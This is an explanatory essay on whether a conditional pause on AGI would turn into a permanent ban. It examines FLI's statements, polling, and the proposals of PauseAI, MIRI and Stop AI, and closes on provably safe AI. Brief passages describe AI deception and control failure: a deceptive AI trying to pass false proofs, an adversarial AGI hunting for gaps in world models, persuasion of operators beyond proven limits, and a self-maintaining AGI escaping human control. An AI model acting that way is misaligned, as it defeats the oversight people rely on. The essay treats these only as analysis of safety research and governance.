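# Would a conditional pause on AGI become a permanent ban?

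## What is a conditional pause, and how could it become permanent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all mental tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is far more capable at nearly all mental tasks than any human, or than all humans together. Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build one or both. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and public figures have asked governments to stop these companies, at least temporarily.

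A conditional pause is a halt to frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, that ends once somebody meets a stated condition, called the exit criterion. A permanent ban has no condition under which anyone would lift it. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals for international limits on AI envisage an end, because open-ended restrictions would forgo the technology's benefits. But if nobody can ever meet the exit criterion, a conditional pause is a permanent ban in practice.

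### Two senses of "conditional"

Some writers use "conditional pause" to mean a pause that starts only if a condition is met, and others to mean one that ends once a condition is met, which causes confusion. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes the first kind in its Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Development would continue by default, but states would agree on a threshold of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and developers above it would face audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable.

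In the sense that matters here, a conditional pause means that development stops first and resumes only when someone has shown that it is safe. The people who want to build have to show safety, whereas under the treaty a public body has to find danger before development stops. The two designs can also be combined. If the institutes ordered a halt, somebody would have to decide when to lift it, so that halt would also need an exit criterion.

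### From six months to two conditions

Many people first met the idea in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. FLI and its co-signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared protocols to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

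That phrase wasn't strictly an exit criterion, though it looks like one. The signatories set a minimum duration and described the protocols as work to do during it, not as a condition for restarting training. They did write elsewhere in the letter that powerful systems should come only once people were confident that the risks would be manageable, which is closer to what campaigners ask for now. Nine days later, in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that the governance measures on its list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

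On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence, this time with no end date. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong support among the public. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and the institute has since counted about 134,000 signatures.

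The target had also narrowed, from every model above GPT-4 to superintelligence alone. That change persuaded the blogger thezvi, who had declined to sign the 2023 letter, to sign this one. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he predicted that a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development for the next few years. That forecast may have been wrong. By July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, were warning in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Rather than a pause, they asked the US government to support work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Others want the prohibition immediately. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti, founder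 of ControlAI, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

Signatories of the 2025 demand disagree about whether it is a pause or a ban. In the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the page carries a later date than the launch), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says: "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing on the news site Stuff, called it a "global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023.

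The wording leaves room for both readings. "Not lifted before" introduces necessary conditions, but the sentence doesn't commit anyone to lifting the prohibition once both are met. The drafters also didn't specify how broad the consensus must be or who would measure it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a broader set of principles published that March, requires scientific consensus that superintelligence *can* be built safely, whereas the 2025 text requires consensus that it *will* be. Scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a company in a hurry would use it, which would satisfy the 2026 wording but not the 2025 wording.

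The definition of superintelligence is similarly inconsistent. The announcement defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the preamble to the Statement uses "essentially all". A machine that outperformed everyone at two thirds of these tasks would meet only the first definition.

### What Americans told the pollsters

Alongside the Statement, FLI released a US poll and announced that 64% of adults thought nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) contains the full results. The firm surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which mentioned the enormous benefits its proponents expect and the extreme risks its critics fear,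 and said how they thought its development should go.

The 64% combines two different answers. Thirty per cent of all respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, which leaves only about 34% for "not until it is safe". FLI's longer write-up, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), names both answers but gives only their combined total for superhuman AI. For a dispute over pauses and bans the split matters more than the total, since almost half of the people behind the headline number chose the permanent ban. They were less absolute about "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and is the nearer match to AGI. There 17% said never and 40% wanted a halt until developers could show that it was controllable and safe. (A separate question, on an immediate pause in advanced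 AI until someone proves it safe, also drew 64% support, so the figure is easy to misreport.)

The general finding looks solid enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether self-interest could lead states to a moratorium, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll that corroborates it. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) put the Statement's formula to 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, and 69% agreed while 9% disagreed. But people who prefer an unconditional prohibition could still agree with a conditional one, so this poll can't show how many of the 69% would ever want the prohibition lifted.

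### The collapse argument

Let C stand for whatever the exit criterion is. The argument that a conditional pause collapses into a ban then runs:

1. Development may resume only if someone has shown C.
2. Nobody can ever show C.
3. So development never resumes.

The logic holds if everyone obeys the rule in step 1. The dispute is over step 2, and whether it is true depends heavily on what C is. C could be a mathematical proof that a superintelligence will never do harm, or it could be agreement among most experts that the risk is tolerable, which is much easier to imagine achieving.

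In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett argues that an indefinite pause is somewhat plausible and would be substantially worse than a brief one. He thinks effective altruists, his audience, would make it more likely by pushing for a generic pause. He distinguishes past moratoria that governments or scientists soon lifted from those that became law. He counts the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research (splicing genetic material from different sources) in 1974 among the short ones. FLI's FAQs cite the same episode as a model, because the Asilomar conference of 1975 prohibited certain experiments and drew up rules under which the rest could go ahead. The episode is decent evidence that a pause can end when the condition for lifting it is an agreed set of precautions, but weak evidence about conditions that demand much more.

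Step 2 could be true because C is impossible. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article that draws on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argues that the control problem has no solution. Some signatories of the 2025 Statement seem to agree. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, nobody can fulfil the first condition, and the Statement amounts to a permanent ban. Bengio signed the same sentence, but on the same page he treats the design of AI that is incapable of harming people as something for science to work out.

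If no safe superintelligence is possible, a rule that allows only safe superintelligence should allow none, so the pause becoming permanent would not obviously be a flaw. Someone who still objected would have to argue that building superintelligence is worth the risk, which is a different complaint from saying that campaigners have disguised a ban as a pause.

Alternatively, C might be true, but nobody could verify it. A safe design could exist, but no available test would distinguish it from a dangerous design that behaves well under testing. The world would then forgo something that was in fact safe. The policy analyst Dean Ball raised a related worry in an exchange that thezvi reproduces. Ball said he would have stayed silent about a flat "we shouldn't do this ever", but "until proven safe" concerned him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo,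 a signatory who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised, because he had assumed that the authors meant the clause as a concession to people like Ball. Ball's point can be taken further. If the evidence of safety has to come from experiments on the prohibited systems, the prohibition prevents researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it.

One reply is that C does not mean proof. In thezvi's view, nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and people instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most other things. He therefore accepts step 2 if C means proof, but rejects it for the condition he thinks he signed.

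Even if step 2 is false, development might never resume, since those in charge could keep the prohibition after someone verifies C. They have a reason to wait, because they will be blamed for a catastrophe if they lift it wrongly but probably won't be blamed for waiting another year. The demand for public buy-in is another obstacle, as voters might remain unconvinced even if scientists reached consensus. If the 30% who answered "never" didn't change their minds, support could not exceed 70%, and nobody has said whether 70% would count as strong. One reader of thezvi's post doubted that any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the two criteria.

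### How long would it last? An illustration

A conditional pause can last for decades without being a permanent ban. Suppose that each year there is the same chance, p, that developers meet C and the authorities accept it. The pause then lasts 1/p years on average, and the chance that it outlasts n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, a figure invented for illustration, the average pause is 20 years, and the chance that it lasts longer than 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

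| Chance per year that C is met and accepted | Average length | Chance of outlasting 20 years | Chance of outlasting 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 36% | 2% |
| 1% | 100 years | 82% | 45% |
| 0% | no end | 100% | 100% |

Only the bottom row is a permanent ban, but the 1% row comes close for anyone alive when the pause begins. The pause would have a 45% chance of still being in force when a child born that day turned 80. Some advocates openly accept a pause this long. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a halt that lasts as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries".

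If C is impossible, or no one can ever verify it, p is zero. Reluctant authorities would more often make p small rather than zero, because governments and public opinion change. The pause would then be very long but might still end.

A constant p is a simplification. Safety research during the pause could raise it each year, or the lack of advanced systems to study could keep it low. The table also leaves out cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites critics who point out that each state has an incentive to defect from a moratorium and continue development. If p is zero and the agreement has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, the pause would last 50 years on average and end without anyone having demonstrated safety.

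The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows p in advance. Suppose someone initially thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or zero. If the pause is still on after 20 years, that person should think there is about a 74% chance that p is zero. After 50 years, the chance should be about 93%. The evidence would never settle the matter while the pause lasted, so people living under it could reasonably keep disagreeing about whether it was a pause or a ban.

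## When would PauseAI, MIRI and Stop AI let development resume?

How long a pause lasts depends on the condition for ending it and on who judges whether it has been met. Three organisations have published fairly specific positions on when development could resume. PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Stop AI is a civil-resistance group that barricades the entrances of AI companies' offices. Only Stop AI demands a permanent ban outright, though PauseAI's condition could prove so hard to meet that its pause would never end.

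### PauseAI: a guarantee, plus democratic control

PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty, signed by every UN member state, that would allow the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if "their safety can be guaranteed". The restriction would apply to models that have more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or are expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and deployments. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt.

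Besides a guarantee of safety, PauseAI wants strong democratic control over any superintelligent system, because it considers such a system too powerful for a single company or country to control. The agency could therefore turn away a company even if it had demonstrated perfect safety.

The proposal doesn't define what would count as a guarantee. Its opening summary sets a softer condition, that "we know how to build them safely". Engineers know how to build bridges safely, but they can't guarantee that a particular bridge will never fall. PauseAI does warn against relying entirely on tests of a model's capabilities, but otherwise the agency would have to decide for itself what counts as a guarantee, and a strict agency might never approve anything.

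PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem (making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend) may be unsolvable. In that case it wants governments never to allow such training, which would make the pause a permanent ban. The prohibition would continue until someone produced the guarantee, even if nobody ever proved alignment unsolvable.

The GPT-4 limit is also out of date. The proposal dates from 9 October 2024, and the same version was still on the group's website in May 2026. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement. The models companies now offer are far more capable than GPT-4. If governments adopted the proposal today, developers could not train a replacement for the systems people already use. A critic might argue that GPT-4 was too cautious a limit, since these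 systems have caused no global catastrophe. That is some evidence about where the danger begins, but it doesn't guarantee that the next model will be safe.

The restrictions would probably also have to grow. PauseAI expects that someone will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It suggests that governments consider limiting the publication of training algorithms and advances in computer hardware. A pause that first applied to a handful of companies could, after a few decades, restrict much of computer science.

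### Holly Elmore's "Pause World"

PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI. Its leadership and approach also differ, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. In 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership, objecting to attacks on people's character.

That leadership is chiefly Holly Elmore, whom *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) identifies as founder and executive director. In an essay on what she calls "Pause World", Elmore asks whether alignment is possible or whether AI development must stay below a certain line forever, and what principled basis such a line could have. She leaves these questions for people to work on once the pause has begun.

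Elmore is clearer about who should answer these questions. She argues that almost everyone whose opinion now counts works for the AI industry or depends on it. Outside academics can't keep up, she says, because the models in a peer-reviewed paper are often at least a year old when it appears. If frontier development paused, independent investigators could catch up and a legitimate scientific consensus could form. She also wants democratic oversight, ideally through a body like the United Nations, though she would consider even a treaty between the US and China an improvement.

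During a pause, scientists would still have plenty of existing models to study, and more time to do it. This partly answers Dean Ball's worry that a prohibition would prevent the research needed to lift it, though it is less certain that their findings would apply to much more powerful systems.

### MIRI: four possible conditions

Of the three groups, MIRI has described in the most detail how a halt could end. In November 2025 its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), partly to show what the prohibition in that year's Statement on Superintelligence could look like in practice. The US and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and restricts research towards superintelligence. People could keep using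 existing models.

The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate, but suggest that the conditions for lifting restrictions might include:

- a strong field of alignment research with a record, over years, of solving alignment-related problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
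- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add requirements about unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical stability.

None of the listed conditions requires a proof, and other sciences have built up track records and reached consensus, so the conditions don't seem impossible to meet. But during the halt, researchers could build a track record only by solving alignment problems in systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues themselves expect far tougher problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure. A consensus would therefore have to rest on theory or on extrapolation from weaker systems, and cautious scientists could reasonably refuse to join it.

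The authors want the agreement to be able to last for decades because they think alignment is probably hard, and confidence in any solution even harder to reach. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. But they argue for planning a longer one because nobody knows how long solving the problem will take, and leaders could always end a long halt early.

### Who could end MIRI's halt

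Ending the halt early would be hard. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, an Executive Council would govern the agreement and could amend it only by consensus. Since the US and China would be its first members, either could block a resumption alone. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. A separate technical body could adjust the training thresholds without a formal amendment, though Council members could veto that as well. All parties would meet every three years to review how the agreement was working, but they would not be required to decide anything.

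Scher and colleagues intend this rigidity to protect against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it could also make the limits much harder to lift. If, for example, each Council member judged independently and had a 70% chance of agreeing that the conditions were met, two members would both agree 49% of the time, and five would all agree only 17% of the time. Real governments wouldn't judge independently, since they would see much the same evidence. But a government could also accept the evidence and still vote no, to extract a concession or because it feared that its rival would race ahead once the limits were gone.

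A country could not legally get around the veto by leaving the agreement. The agreement has no end date, and a withdrawing country would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then worked on superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it, with military force as a last resort.

In practice the halt might end anyway. Scher and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which also had unlimited duration, but the US withdrew from it in 2019. They foresee a worse possibility for their own agreement, in which leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building it themselves. If they chose to build it, development would resume with none of the four conditions met.

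### Why MIRI does not want to monitor AI forever

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's website, a monitoring regime could not last forever, because either researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI or some rogue actor would get around the ban.

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If the restrictions on research failed completely and this trend continued for ten years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would then take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single modern AI chip could do in less than a day. Inspectors would find this much harder to detect than training in a data centre, because they can't watch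 every computer in the world. This is the main reason MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips, though it doesn't expect the restrictions to hold indefinitely.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think monitoring shouldn't last forever. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level of competence would require draconian control of people's thoughts and activities. Even if it didn't, they would think it a poor choice, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become whatever they wish to be. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they reject the idea that society must either accept the risks of AI or stay on one planet until it dies out.

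Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to use the pause to enhance human intelligence with biotechnology, until researchers were so good at judging their own work that they would never expect a project to finish on time unless it really would. They think the trial and error of ordinary science can't work for superintelligence, because the first serious error would leave no chance to try again, so they want scientists who could get it right on the first attempt.

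The pause would then last until there were people better able to produce and judge evidence about AI, rather than until the evidence itself improved. If the enhancement had to happen before birth, the first enhanced researchers would need about two decades to grow up, which fits the agreement's long horizon. But enhancement is not among the agreement's conditions, and it would not remove the Council's veto. The new researchers would still have to convince officials in Washington and Beijing, who might be no smarter than today's, that they had solved the problem.

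### Does the agreement have an exit plan?

Critics on the forum LessWrong have complained that the agreement lacks a good exit plan. One of them, Thomas Larsen, helped release *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's rival plan for a managed slowdown. He thinks the agreement would slow safety research on the kinds of AI system that exist now, a major drawback that he says could reasonably be summed up as the lack of a good exit plan. He also worries that such regimes break down before they achieve their purpose, as he says they often did in war games he ran with his colleagues.

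Larsen was answering a forum user's summary of the debate, and the user didn't accept that Plan A had more of an exit plan than MIRI did. MIRI's proposed agreement would create a governing body that can change the rules, and that body could use its judgement once developers produced credible safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use). The user argued that anything more specific would be artificial because people in the future will be better informed. Larsen replied that once the body began approving development, the world would more or less be following Plan A.

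Larsen and MIRI seem to mean different things by "exit plan". The agreement contains a procedure for resuming, so the charge that it has no exit plan is too strong. But it doesn't set out much of a programme for producing the evidence that the procedure needs. An appendix describes a stage in which the world directs its capacity towards the problems blocking safe superintelligence, followed by a stage in which it builds it. However, Scher and colleagues call this sequence hypothetical and say little about which experiments researchers could run. MIRI notes that the technical body may authorise some specialised training for narrow safety purposes, so safety research wouldn't stop completely. Larsen's objection is strongest if the crucial experiments need models above the threshold. It is weaker if they don't, or if human enhancement is the real plan, and he is sympathetic to a pause that lasts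 until enhancement arrives.

### Stop AI and "safe forever"

Stop AI gives no condition for resuming development. Its proposal, whose latest references date from around the end of 2024, calls for governments to ban AGI permanently, defining it as AI that is more intelligent and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. The restrictions would start far below that level. Governments would destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, disband the companies devoted to making them, and eventually cap the training of any neural network at 10¹² operations.

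Stop AI's cap of 10¹² operations looks like a mistake. The group compares it with the power of IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Watson's rating was in operations per second, while the cap is on total operations. A modern AI chip performs 10¹² operations in about a thousandth of a second. The cap would rule out nearly every useful neural network, including the domain-specific tools that Stop AI says it would leave some room for.

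(In April 2026 Goldman reported that Pause AI and Stop AI were facing questions after an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Stop AI's proposal commits the group to nonviolence and to condemning anyone who turns violent.)

Stop AI thinks nobody should ever build AGI. It argues that nobody should build AGI without proof that it will stay safe forever, and that no experiment can provide that proof.

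Stop AI's claim about experiments is correct. If a system ran for ten years without a catastrophe, an observer could rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual risk above about 26%. Ruling out an annual risk above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Developers could accumulate those years faster by running thousands of copies at once, but the copies would share the same flaws, and a system might behave well only until it had the power to do otherwise. However, evidence might also come from a mathematical proof. Stop AI demands "proof" but rules out only "experimental evidence", and doesn't show that a mathematical proof is out of reach.

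The demand for permanent safety is easier to attack, since no technology meets it. Nobody has shown that aeroplanes will be safe forever. People fly because investigators can study a crash and engineers can fix the cause. Nobody could do that after an AGI error that killed everyone, which is a good reason to hold AGI to a far higher standard than aviation. Small risks also add up over time. If the annual risk of catastrophe were one in 10,000 and never fell, the chance of catastrophe would be about 10% within 1,000 years and 63% within 10,000.

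A far higher standard does not require certainty, though. Without AGI, a pandemic or an asteroid that AGI might have stopped could still cause extinction, so a rule against every course of action that might lead to it would forbid both building AGI and not building it.

Irreversibility is also a better argument for a pause than for a permanent ban. A pause leaves the decision to people who may know more, while a permanent ban, like a catastrophe, would take it from them, whatever they had learned. Stop AI's best reply is that there is nothing to learn, because no one could ever control an AGI. Its argument from experiment can't support that reply, because it shows at most that people couldn't confirm an AGI was safe, even if it was.

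Remmelt Ellen, who has defended Stop AI's position on LessWrong, argues for the stronger claim. A critic asked him why failures in AI would build up until everyone is dead, when people in semiconductor factories notice and correct errors. Ellen answered that factories depend on living workers and a whole human economy, so a factory that harmed too many people would stop running. He argues that an AGI that could maintain itself would escape that constraint, and only its control systems would protect people. He thinks those systems could not track and correct all the effects of the AGI's machinery on the world, because a control system is simpler than the machinery it controls. He concludes that AGI would converge on human extinction.

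Ellen says he has never claimed to have a mathematical proof of this. He says the researcher he works with, Forrest Landry, has reasoned it through in a formal notation that isn't mathematics, and is now working with Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model. The critic who raised the factories also objected, in the same comment, to Ellen's evolutionary argument that selection favours AI systems that serve their own needs. The critic wrote that people can change the incentives AI systems face, and that evolutionary arguments have often misled respected scientists. Ellen answered that this is why modelling evolution in AI takes extra care. Ellen's point about dependence on workers is good because it identifies a real safeguard that a self-sufficient AGI would lack. But it falls well short of showing that no other safeguard could ever work, which the case for a permanent ban depends on.

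Stop AI has also designed its proposed regulator to keep the ban permanent. It wants a US federal agency whose members are technical experts, do not benefit from AI and, most importantly, believe that the control problem is impossible to solve. Stop AI reasons that anyone else would fail to enforce a permanent ban. But an official who was convinced by evidence of a solution would then no longer be qualified to assess it, so even if someone found a way to control AGI, the agency would almost certainly not accept it.

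| | Condition for resuming | Who decides | If nobody ever meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Guaranteed safety and strong democratic control | An international AI safety agency | No training beyond GPT-4 level, ever |
| Elmore (PauseAI US) | Left open; she hopes for an independent scientific consensus | Independent scientists, under democratic oversight | AI may have to stay below a line forever |
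| MIRI, in Scher and colleagues | Possibly an alignment track record, consensus on methods, misuse controls and a monitored global project | The US and China, by consensus | The halt continues until the agreement fails; Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced humans find a way out first |
| Stop AI | None | A US agency whose members believe control is impossible | Not applicable: the ban is permanent from the start |

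## What would "provably safe" mean, and can it be achieved?

PauseAI wants a guarantee of safety before development resumes, and Stop AI thinks nobody should build AGI without proof that it will stay safe forever. A mathematical proof is the obvious candidate for either. It can cover situations nobody has tested, so Stop AI's objection to experiments doesn't apply to it. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a specification, which is an exact written statement of what the system must or must not do.

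The most ambitious plan for applying this to AGI comes from *Provably safe systems* (2023), by physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and computer scientist Steve Omohundro. They call their plan the only path to controllable AGI.

### From a neural network to a proof

The plan has six steps:

1. Developers train a neural network, which learns an algorithm for a task that nobody knew how to program.
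2. An AI turns the algorithm into ordinary code. It could write the code directly or extract it from the network through mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's internals how it computes its outputs.
3. People, with help from AI, write the specification.
4. An AI searches for a proof that the code meets the specification.
5. A simple checking program, which people rather than AI must write, goes through the proof.
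6. Hardware runs the code only if the proof passes.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s, is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, because language models' inner workings look too messy to verify. They don't expect this to reduce performance much, because they think that although networks excel at learning, ordinary code could run a good algorithm just as efficiently once a network has found it.

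Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If each step of a proof offered only two choices, a proof of 40 steps would have 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. Splitting it into two independent proofs of 20 steps would leave about two million, which is one reason Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to get good at finding proofs. A checker has to read only the one proof it receives. The checker for MetaMath, a formal system that can express nearly all of mathematics, takes about 300 lines of code. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they didn't trust, because even a deceptive AI can't get a false theorem past a sound checker.

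An extreme example came in November 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the proof is 17.4 million lines long, and six checking programs have verified it.

### What follows from Gödel's theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires proof. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his better-known incompleteness theorem), which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this, and the fact that computers have a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AGI may well find it.

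If a system is finite and the axioms describe it completely, it can in principle be proved safe or shown to be unsafe by listing every state it can reach. If none of those states is unsafe, the list is a proof of safety, and if one is, that state is the violation. But the list may be far too long to write. A device with 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Shorter proofs often exist, but they aren't guaranteed, so a system can be safe even if nobody ever finds a proof.

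A bigger problem is that the theorem applies only to the system as the axioms describe it. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves mention an attack in which somebody hides an extra capacitor in a chip, and a rare instruction slowly charges it until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's digital logic would still be valid, because that logic doesn't include the capacitor. They also want proofs about the physical hardware, but those proofs would need a model of the hardware, which could also leave something out.

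The specification can also miss what people care about. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a requirement like "nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials" is fairly easy to specify, and they suggest starting with such tasks before worrying about how to formalise "don't drive humanity extinct". A proof that an AI never opens a network connection wouldn't cover what it might persuade its operator to do.

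Omohundro has since put the argument slightly differently, saying that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. That is plausible, given how many security holes people find in ordinary software, but it is an observation about engineering and doesn't follow from Gödel's theorem.

The 2023 paper's passage on step 2 is its most awkward for a pause. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI may need to be at least as intelligent as an AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code. That route to safety might therefore work only after somebody has built an AGI, which some researchers think would be too late. A pause that waited for this kind of proof would prohibit the system needed to produce it. Using a separate AI to extract the code might avoid this problem, if interpretability were good enough.

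### Can anyone prove that a molecule is harmless?

One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus and then hires a laboratory to make its DNA. Under their proposal, the design AI would produce only molecules that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety.

To prove that a new sequence sent to such a machine is harmless, somebody would need a formal definition of harm and a model of everything the molecule might do. It might encode a virus, or someone might insert it into a human cell with a gene-editing tool. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the plan, argues that even for viruses alone, a precise prediction would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years.

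Dickson notes that in 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell with two billion atoms, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body for a year would take almost 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if human cells were equally simple and never interacted. The simulation would also require accurate starting data, and Google's researchers needed years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of one human brain.

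Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing tool, similarly argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some researchers claim too much for formal verification, though he likes the method. He thinks proving that DNA is safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since much of the biology is still unknown.

Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark meant for a body such as a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences, not for an automatic judge to decide which are safe. The proof would establish only that a rogue AI could not make the machine produce anything else. That is far more feasible, because it requires a model of a machine rather than of a human body, but it is a much smaller claim than "provably safe for humans". The board would judge each sequence by ordinary biology, and researchers who wanted a new molecule for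 a vaccine would have to wait for the board's approval.

Even the smaller proof would need some physical inspection. Dickson asks how anyone would know that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, for which engineers formally verified software on the lander. They proved that the code was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk.

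Hatfield-Dodds also objects that nobody can usefully verify the networks themselves. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Omohundro agrees that verifying today's large networks is unlikely to be practical. He would instead put a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world. The network could compute anything, but it would have to supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper would allow only actions with valid proofs.

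### Proving that the risk is small

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues including Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a looser version of the plan. It has three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The proof could show that the probability of harm stays below a stated limit, rather than that harm is impossible. This standard is closer to how engineers treat bridges and aeroplanes.

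Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose the proof shows that the probability of catastrophe is at most ε if the model is right, and let δ be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then the overall probability of catastrophe is at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, the bound is about 1%, or 10,000 times the figure in the proof. Lowering ε further would hardly reduce the bound, and no proof that assumes the model is right can establish δ.

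Omohundro answers that every engineering discipline copes with a complicated world by using simplified models. Chip designers, for instance, follow design rules that give strong assurance that their chips will work. That is a fair reply when nothing is searching for the places where a model fails, but Tegmark and Omohundro's own argument involves an adversarial AGI that does search for them.

Still, this version would make an exit criterion less hopeless. Experts could test a world model, widen its safety margins and argue about δ, much as they do for nuclear reactors. They would be judging evidence rather than checking a proof, so they could disagree.

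### Rice's theorem and three impossibility results

Some computer scientists think AGI could not be provably safe even with a perfect model of the world. They usually start from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. It covers any property that depends only on what a program does, such as "never launches a missile", and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that every such property is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

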